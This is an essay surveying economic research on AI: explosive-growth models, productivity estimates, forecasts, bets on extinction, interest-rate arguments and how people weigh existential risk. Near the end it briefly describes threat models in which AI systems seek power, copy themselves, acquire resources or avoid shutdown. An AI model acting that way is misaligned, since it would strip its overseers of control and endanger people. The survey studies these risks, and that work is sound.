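*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which the well-known economists Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote for a conference in 2017, did more than any other paper to make the subject respectable. It discusses superintelligence by name, credits the intelligence explosion to Good and Vinge, and lists Yudkowsky's 2013 report among the mathematical treatments. It also separates two things people had been calling a singularity. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a certain date, as computer power does in Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law.

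In one of their models, a Type II explosion can happen before machines have taken over everything. Let a be the share of tasks in producing goods that machines do, and b the share in research. Let f measure how much existing knowledge helps people find more, and k how strongly knowledge raises output. Growth explodes if

k/(1 − a) × b/(1 − f) > 1

If a, b and f all equal one half, the left side is 2k, so any k above one half is enough. The published proof contained a mistake. In notes on his copy, Charles Jones thanks Trammell for finding it and supplying a correct proof, and adds that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro has since produced an elegant one.

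This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means that enough machine work can always make up for scarce human work. Aghion and colleagues thought a value below 1 was the natural one to study. They pointed out that with a value above 1, accumulating ordinary capital would be enough to make growth explode, even without automation. With a value below 1, the tasks that only people can do limit overall growth.

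### What the last tenth of the work is worth

A simple example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, every task gets a fixed amount of labour and equipment, and AI raises productivity in 90% of tasks by a factor of x. The other 10% stay as they are. If Y is output compared with its starting level, the standard formula becomes

1/Y = 0.9/x + 0.1

| Productivity in 90% of tasks | Total output |
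|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times |

Automating only some tasks is like speeding up only some steps of a job. If a job has ten one-hour steps and nine become instant, it still takes an hour. A tenfold rise in output would be large, averaging 8% growth a year over thirty years, but it would happen only once. Growth would then depend on the remaining tasks.

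The figure is sensitive to both assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited productivity in 90% of tasks only just doubles output, while with 0.8 it multiplies output by 10,000. Workers could also move between tasks. If everyone no longer needed in the 90% moves to the remaining 10%, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold. Not everyone can retrain as a nurse or an electrician, so the real effect would be somewhere between the results for fixed and fully mobile labour.

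Automating the last 10% of tasks removes the limit, even if machines do them no better than people did. All inputs can now grow together, because an economy can build more machines but not more people. Growth is then roughly the share of output that people invest, multiplied by output per dollar of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out. Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If it takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. If better technology reduces the capital needed to $1, it grows by 20%, and at 50 cents by 45%. This is a Type I explosion, because growth keeps rising as long as technology improves.

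Workers' incomes change just as abruptly. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, until people do almost none of them. Labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and everything else has become cheap. The fall in wages that Hanson described happens only when machines can do those tasks too.

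#### Limits that remain after full automation

Aghion and colleagues also looked for reasons why growth might not explode even if every task were automated. They suggest that ideas may become harder to find, and compare research to fishing, where AI could replace the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. Natural laws also limit some tasks. Power stations have improved only modestly, while computers have become about a hundred billion times faster. That improvement in computing did not speed up economic growth, as Hanson had pointed out to Finney in 1998.

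Their third reason concerns incentives. A firm invests in a new product because it expects to profit before something better appears. If machines make the next invention arrive almost at once, that profit disappears, and the firm has no reason to pay for any human research the process still needs. They also guessed that inventors would keep discoveries secret instead of patenting them if machines could copy a published design immediately, which would weaken one of Hanson's reasons for expecting ideas to spread.

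Their model of superintelligence separates thinking from physical work. An AI improves its own thinking, and if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, its intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But if half of all tasks are physical and the elasticity is again 0.5, unlimited intelligence only doubles output at first, with inputs fixed. Any further increase depends on whether the AI can invent ways to make physical work more productive. Yudkowsky always assumed that it could, through nanotechnology or something similar, while Hanson doubted that it could do so quickly. The model allows for both possibilities and gives no reason to prefer either.

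### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, published a much lower estimate that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. To do this, he multiplied the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving there.

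Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI in 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested savings of about 27% on labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the average saving on total costs for these tasks is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered this estimate because the experiments had used easy tasks, such as writing a short business document.

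The multiplication is hard to fault, so critics have questioned its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of method with different assumptions about adoption and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, as Karger and colleagues report. As an illustration, if AI affected half of all tasks, firms used it in half of those, and it saved 30%, the gain over ten years would be 7.5%, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure.

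A more basic objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it addresses a different question from Davidson's. Acemoglu took his list of tasks from a study of what GPT-4 could do, and he left out new scientific discoveries. His method also works only for small changes, because the shares it relies on would change if machines did most of the work. His figure could be right about the AI of 2024 without being evidence against Davidson, who was asking about machines that could replace nearly everyone.

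### Measuring the loop in AI research

In 1998 Hanson asked the Extropians whether anyone had figures for the number of hardware researchers, and nobody did. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues supplied them about twenty years later in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Computer chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more effort than the last. Economists usually, and rightly, cite this paper as evidence of diminishing returns, but the effort would have to rise by 100% with each doubling to stop the explosion in Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law.

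For AI, the most thorough attempt so far is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and possibly with inventing it, but avoids it in its own analysis because people use it so differently. For example, METR (2026), where two of the paper's nine authors work, notes that some writers count any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require growth that keeps speeding up or a process that runs without people.

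Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more people or computing power. Good had thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but in their model rising difficulty or a shortage of some other input can prevent it. The condition for acceleration is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

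return to research × effect of AI's ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI's ability > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The third number, based on ability as measured by Epoch AI's index, is about 6.5. The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

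The paper had almost no direct evidence about this, so it made a rough estimate. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the power 16 is about 4. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

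There are reasons to think 9% is too high. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a fourfold gain for engineers does not mean four times as much research. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The threshold is no more certain. Estimates in the paper of how fast algorithms improve range from 2.5 to 10 times a year for the largest models. If nothing else changes, a true figure of 2.5 would raise the threshold to about 18%, while a figure of 10 would lower it to about 7%, which would mean the acceleration had already begun. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so recent research effort may have grown much faster than was assumed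 in the paper, which would raise the threshold. The loop seems to be near the critical strength, but nobody can say on which side. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a large acceleration is possible.

The effect of each point is probably rising as well, because recent models help researchers and early ones did not. A two-year average could stay below the threshold even after the latest models had passed it.

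#### Where an acceleration might stop

An acceleration could begin and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. Their formula is nearly the same as the formula for 90% of tasks, and progress stalls for the same reason. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the first few baskets fill quickly, but the owner can learn little from them about the rest of the tree.

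AI might also improve rapidly at research on algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere. A program can test immediately whether new code runs faster, but it takes longer to find out whether a company has chosen the right strategy. Mathematics and software could therefore advance rapidly while the economy grows at its usual pace. Yudkowsky paid little attention to this outcome because he expected a machine that was good at improving itself to become good at everything.

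Better AI can also speed up its own improvement by bringing in revenue, which pays for more computers and data. Davidson, Korinek and two other economists developed the mathematics for networks of such feedback loops in an April 2026 paper. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can do so together. In a simplified version of their condition, the strengths of the loops add up, so a research loop with a strength of 0.5 and two economic loops with strengths of 0.3 each total 1.1, which is enough. Yudkowsky had argued for the research loop and Hanson for the economic ones, and in this model the loops reinforce each other. The money can also flow within a single company, which makes the combination less reassuring than Hanson's version.

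*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition by comparing AI progress with an epidemic. Its "reproduction number" is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. Yudkowsky had used the number k in the same way when he compared AI to Fermi's reactor. In the paper's model, the reproduction number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be very fast while the number is still below 1, so speed alone is poor evidence for either side.

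### Firms, productivity and young workers

A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is just under half a percentage point a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate but far below explosive growth.

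Evidence about young workers is more worrying, though hard to interpret. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar decline. One explanation is that AI can replace what graduates learn from books but not what people learn from years of work.

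Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. But Karger and colleagues report that the decline was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, firms that used it should have cut more jobs than other firms. Other research found that employment in American industries exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those industries had not fallen. The overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

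This evidence shows that AI's ability can be a poor guide to its economic effect, but it doesn't test the models of explosive growth, which apply when machines can do almost everything. Wladawsky-Berger quotes a newspaper article that describes economists as still seeing little evidence of disruption to jobs but starting to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

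The survey by Karger and colleagues was partly meant to test whether economists expect modest growth because they doubt that AI will become very capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked the same questions of economists, people who work on AI at companies and think tanks, "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and the American public.

They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any programming job that takes an expert five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days, as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast how the American economy would perform under it.

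| Group | People | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress (median) | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 52 | 62% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 401 | 59% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists and AI specialists agree almost exactly about what AI will be able to do by 2030, but differ about how it would then affect the economy. Researchers found that the economic effects were also the main source of disagreement among individual experts. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the technology. Forecasts varied more within each group than between the two, so knowing that someone is an economist is less useful for predicting their forecast than one might expect.

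The economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% if rapid progress produces machines that surpass people at most tasks, one percentage point above their median forecast of 2.5% with no scenario assumed. That extra point would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be. In the example of fixed tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity in just 20% of tasks would produce the same gain. Even the AI specialists' forecast of 5.3% means the economy would double in about 13 years, whereas Hanson, an economist, had expected it to double in weeks or months.

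*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, includes the economists' reasons for their forecasts. They mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power stations and data centres, an ageing population and trade wars. Some pointed out that no rich country had ever sustained growth above 10%. Those who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs, which is again the loop from output to ideas.

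These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, nearly twenty years after the machines in the rapid scenario appear. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, since no economy has ever had machines that could do most of its work. Some respondents may not have fully imagined the scenario. Or they may have imagined it better than their critics and considered obstacles such as planning permission, professional licensing and customers who prefer a human.

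The results also call for some caution because only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, though participants were paid. Only two of the economists who completed it came from the group of especially well-known ones. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, with little effect on the results, but no adjustment can show how the 97% of invited experts who didn't complete the survey would have answered.

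The finding that the disagreement is about economics also needs qualifying. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the forecasts run to 2050, so two people could accept the same scenario and still expect very different AI by 2050. The rapid scenario also says that AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all of them. In the growth models, automating most tasks produces a large one-off gain, while automating all of them produces explosive growth. If a specialist expects AI to master the last tenth of tasks soon after 2030 and an economist expects it never will, they disagree about AI, even though their disagreement would appear to be about economics.

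Earlier surveys suggest that people's views of those last tasks are unsettled. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead, the forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do all of them by 2116, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks.

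## How economists weigh the risk of extinction

A forecast of growth in the late 2040s assumes that people will still exist then. Bryan Caplan, the economist who was surprised in 2013 that Hanson took superintelligence seriously, was confident enough of this to bet Yudkowsky on it. Caplan had earlier challenged people who lose sleep over one particular disaster to explain why it frightened them more than all the others. Ten months before the bet, Yudkowsky replied by asking which steps in the argument for dangerous AI Caplan rejected, starting with the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal (Caplan, 2016).

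### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan (2017) announced the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether unaligned AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended this way by that date. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if somebody uses an obedient AI to end the world on purpose.

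The optimist has to pay first for the same reason. Nobody can collect on a correct bet that everyone will die, so the pessimist needs the money while there is still time to spend it.

Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, $100 doubles in thirteen years through interest alone. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since he would not have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either.

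Sumner's question shows that the bet can reveal little about what either man believes about extinction. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar now, he expects to gain only if he puts the chance of extinction above 50%, because only then is the expected repayment on the $200 he would owe below $100. But if a bank would lend him $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead, and the bank couldn't collect after extinction either. The bank loan is therefore better for him whatever he believes about AI. Caplan's side reveals just as little if he would otherwise have saved the $100. Extinction would have made those savings worthless too, so he only had to compare interest rates.

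In 2016, Yudkowsky lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on AlphaGo and on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. So Yudkowsky asked, half joking, whether Caplan would bet on the world's survival. He warned readers not to infer a strong belief from their bet.

A smaller wager is more informative. A reader with the username "entirelyuseless" wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Interest makes much less difference when the payout is a hundred to one. If Yudkowsky took the terms seriously, he thought humanity had a chance of at most a few percent of surviving such a machine.

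In 2026 Caplan bet against a second opponent, Greg Colburn. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colburn $250, and that Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around on 1 January 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, so Colburn is in effect borrowing at more than 19% a year above inflation, a rate few people would accept on an ordinary loan. Caplan added that he had never met anyone who feared AI and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the time left. He thought they obviously would if they were serious. But someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 20% chance still sees an 80% chance that he will have to repay the debt, and most lenders would ask how he planned to do so.

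Caplan also has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky about whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he explained that Karnofsky expected a dramatic change but had not decided whether it would be good or bad. The two possibilities are equivalent in an argument about interest rates.

### The argument from interest rates

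People save partly because they expect to need the money later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to. If enough people expect either, lenders have less money to offer and real interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, and in November they turned it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did.

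The argument uses a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, it reads

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The symbol θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, a person whose consumption rises by 1% values another dollar 1% less. Chow and colleagues counted the extinction risk as part of ρ, which gives the same answer.

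With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the formula gives these rates:

| What people expect | ρ | θg | δ | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth of 2% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth of 30% | 1% | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Normal growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

At the end of 2022 the American government could borrow for thirty years at 1.6% above inflation. Chow and colleagues used a fuller model to calculate what the rate should have been if investors believed a well-known forecast that gave transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would bring growth of 30% a year. The model gave a thirty-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. If investors had expected a 50% chance of its arrival within five years, the rate would have been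 13 percentage points higher. In their data on such bonds, real rates had never gone above 5%.

They concluded that market prices were inconsistent with the shortest AI timelines. Anyone who disagreed could try to profit by betting against long-term bonds, because a rise of three percentage points in long-term interest rates would cut the price of one long-term bond fund by about 60%. Christiano had written that he was betting against thirty-year government bonds.

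Interest rates are much less informative about whether AI will be safe. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Investors have nearly the same reason to stop saving whether they expect AI to go extremely well or to kill everyone.

The argument has more direct evidence for its claim about growth than for its claim about extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have usually come before faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades. There is no record of extinction to examine, so Chow and colleagues looked at how individuals respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are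 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but they do not show that bond traders can recognise a danger to everybody.

#### Why rates might stay low anyway

Growth might be uncertain as well as fast. People then save more in case it is lower than they expect, which reduces the rate, so the formula also subtracts half of θ² times the variance of growth. Suppose people expect growth to average 5% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and θ is 2. The rate is then 1% + 10% − 8%, or 3%, the same as in normal times. A standard deviation of 20 points is enormous, but people also predict an enormous range of outcomes for advanced AI.

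Fast growth raises interest rates only if it also makes money less useful to the people who have it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." People may get more of what they already buy, or new things to buy. If a treatment for ageing goes on sale in 2045, people who expect it have a very good reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep rates low in this way, and so could a strong wish to be richer than one's neighbours. In both cases, a risk of extinction would still push rates up.

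Another objection is that only a few people may get rich, while everyone else would go on saving, perhaps more than before. Chow and colleagues answered that the rich few would influence prices most because they would have the most money to invest. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. In the model, competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If the model is right, low rates are even harder to reconcile with a belief that such AI is close.

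The weakest part of the argument is the claim that traders would correct the price. Someone who bets on higher rates profits only when other investors change their minds, which they would have years to do in a slow takeoff but no time to do in an overnight takeoff that kills everyone. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that a believer could still gain by borrowing at low rates and spending the money. However, income and property limit how much a person can borrow, so a small group of believers cannot move the market for American government debt very far. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon, but weaker evidence that they are right.

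### Bond yields around new AI models

Many things besides AI affect interest rates, including ageing populations and central banks. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at how yields on American government bonds changed around the release of major models in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the government repays it. If a new model made investors expect extinction or faster growth, yields should have risen.

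Bond yields fell after the AI model releases instead of rising. For most maturities the median fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower fifteen trading days later. In the simple model that Andrews and Farboodi used to interpret this, the average release either made investors expect slower growth or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (an end to all scarcity) by about 0.2 percentage points. Bond prices don't show which of these two outcomes investors expect, because a bond's repayment would be worth nothing to its owner in either case.

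The figure of 0.2 points is hard to take literally. Fifteen releases with that effect would lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance by about 3 points in two years. Their estimate would have had to start at least that high, or rise again between releases. A 3% yearly chance is more than the entire thirty-year real interest rate at the end of 2022.

Later results make it unlikely that yields fell because the new models disappointed investors. The July 2026 version by Andrews and Farboodi covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell mostly around the releases that a crowd of forecasters took as good news about AI progress. Investors may have expected better AI to hurt most people's incomes, or they may have become less certain about the future and wanted safe assets. The 2025 version found little sign of greater uncertainty, which in its model should have affected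 distant years more than near ones. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, The Two Cents also doubts that lower growth expectations fully explain the fall in yields.

Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that something else could have moved yields on those dates. If AI did move them, investors take its effects on the whole economy seriously, but yields fall in response to progress instead of rising as Chow and colleagues predicted. Forecasters who treat rising interest rates as a sign of transformative AI would then be watching for a change in the wrong direction.

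### Jones on growth and existential risk

The economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth, asked how much risk people should accept. In "The A.I. Dilemma", a 2023 working paper, he imagined a society that can choose how many years to use AI. Each year it does, consumption grows at a rate g and everyone dies with probability δ. Both the growth and the risk end when the society stops using AI.

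The choice depends on what people would pay to live longer. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones put it at about 6 for the United States, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Another year of AI then brings a gain of g and costs δ × v, so the society should go on until

v = g / δ

In his main example, g is 10% and δ is 1%, so it should stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them, while staying alive matters as much as before. How quickly v rises depends on θ, the same number as in the interest-rate formula.

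| θ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, and the society accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to become 55 times richer. If θ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last, and the society stops within five years. Economists use both values. Chow and colleagues took 1 as their baseline, but they did not suggest that anyone should risk human extinction on that basis.

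The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the yearly risk δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never start, whatever θ is. With θ at 1, raising the risk from 1% to 1.5% a year reduces the best period of use from forty years to less than seven. Two people who agree on all the economic assumptions could therefore support opposite policies because one's estimate of the yearly risk is a percentage point higher.

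Jones also considered AI that lengthens life, which raises the acceptable risk more than any amount of wealth would. In a similar calculation, people discount the future by 1% a year, 1% of them die each year, and consumption grows at 2% without AI and 10% with it. With θ at 2, they should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to about 5% for the faster growth. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify only about 7%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, they should accept up to 29%, because they are now risking years of life to gain more years of life, which don't lose value as extra consumption does.

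This is close to Yudkowsky's 1998 argument against a year's delay and has the same limitation of counting only people now alive. Anyone who thinks, as Bostrom does, that losing all future generations would be much worse than the deaths of eight billion people should accept far less risk.

#### Spending to reduce the risk

In the 2023 model, people can only use AI or stop. Jones added the choice of spending money to reduce the risk in a 2025 paper, "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. American officials usually value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety measures. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person.

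In most of the cases Jones tried, the best level of spending on AI safety was above 1% of output a year, even for people who cared nothing about later generations. That is far more than anyone spends now. The result depends on the spending reducing the risk, but a small reduction is enough. With output of about $85,000 per person, spending 1% for ten years costs $8,500 each. If a life is worth $10 million, the spending pays for itself when it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk.

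Economists have no data on how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. Yudkowsky would now say that more of the same research would barely reduce it, in which case the only decision left is whether to stop. Both of Jones's models also treat humanity as a single decision-maker, which leaves out Vinge's argument against bans. A government that expected its rivals to continue would see much less benefit in stopping than these models suggest, although it could still spend money on safety.

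### Cowen, Alexander and uncertainty

Jones used δ = 1% as an example. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson and Caplan, argued on his blog Marginal Revolution that nobody knew enough to give such a number much weight. He wrote that people in rich countries had spent their lives in an unusually stable period, which AI was about to end. He argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen their effects, and that predictions about AI, including detailed predictions of extinction, deserved no more trust than predictions made then. He thought stagnation and letting China get ahead were also dangerous, and he wanted people to accept the uncertainty and go forward with AI.

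Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days. He called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an enormous alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would feel safe just because they couldn't predict what the aliens would do.

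Alexander was right that doubt about a probability does not make it smaller. Someone who is half sure that the risk is zero and half sure that it is 20% should act as though it is 10%. But Cowen also had a better argument: people have predicted a great many catastrophes, and nearly all of them failed to happen. That record supports a low starting estimate if AI is comparable to earlier inventions, but not if it is comparable to the arrival of a more capable species. So the two men had returned to the question of which past cases to learn from, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008.

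A reader of Astral Codex Ten described the problem as a choice of starting assumption. Some people assume there is no risk until convinced otherwise, and others assume there is a risk until convinced that AI is safe. Another reader questioned the idea that more intelligent species easily dominate the rest, pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but could not get rid of them.

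Safety researchers had encountered the argument from uncertainty many times. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) gave it its own category, "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They included the claim that safety work is pointless until people understand intelligence better, and replied that research on the safety of today's systems was already producing results. The survey is a useful collection of objections, but it sorts them by their supposed mistakes, so it has no category for an objection that might be correct.

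Standard economics only partly supports Cowen. When a decision is hard to reverse and people expect to learn more, they should usually move slowly. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached this result in 2023 for a technology that might cause a disaster short of extinction. As Chow and colleagues summarise it, people should adopt such a technology gradually if they cannot abandon it later. This supports caution about how widely to use AI, but not necessarily a ban. Cowen could also answer that losing a lead to China would be hard to reverse.

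#### The demand for a model

That spring Cowen also asked people who feared extinction to produce a formal model of how it would happen, as climate scientists had done for global warming, so that others could examine the assumptions. He said he had found none, despite about twenty years of discussion. In 1998 Hanson had asked the Extropians for a published analysis, and he had not received one either. Cowen also asked whether those who expected doom were betting against the market.

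The closest thing to a reply was a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps. One is that people can build AI that plans and acts in the world, and another is that some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended. He gave each step a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Critics can see which step they disagree with, which is much of what Cowen was asking for. But each probability is one person's judgement, whereas climate models are supported by temperature records.

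Jones's model, which appeared later in 2023, was formal enough for any economist, but it takes the yearly risk as given, and Cowen had wanted a model that explained that number. The lack of such a model is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that extinction is likely, and equally to Caplan, who scoffs at the possibility without a model of his own.

### Why informed people disagree

Even if nobody can calculate the risk, researchers can ask why informed people's estimates differ so much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about it, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The "concerned" participants were AI specialists, who gave a median forecast of a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

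For eight weeks the participants read one another's arguments, discussed them and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change somebody's forecast for 2100. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' advance estimates, learning the answer would on average close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

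Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. But when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. So the sceptics also thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected the worst effects to take much longer and thought people would probably survive them.

Only 22 people took part, and all had agreed to spend weeks on the question. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a much larger source that needed nobody's cooperation, 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to 2026. Language models broke down what the guests said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. Human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations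 about 196.

The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as genuine contradictions and identified the premises where each disagreement began. To see which kinds of premise cause the most disagreement, the researchers compared how often each kind was the starting point with how often it appears in the arguments.

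| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of starting points for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

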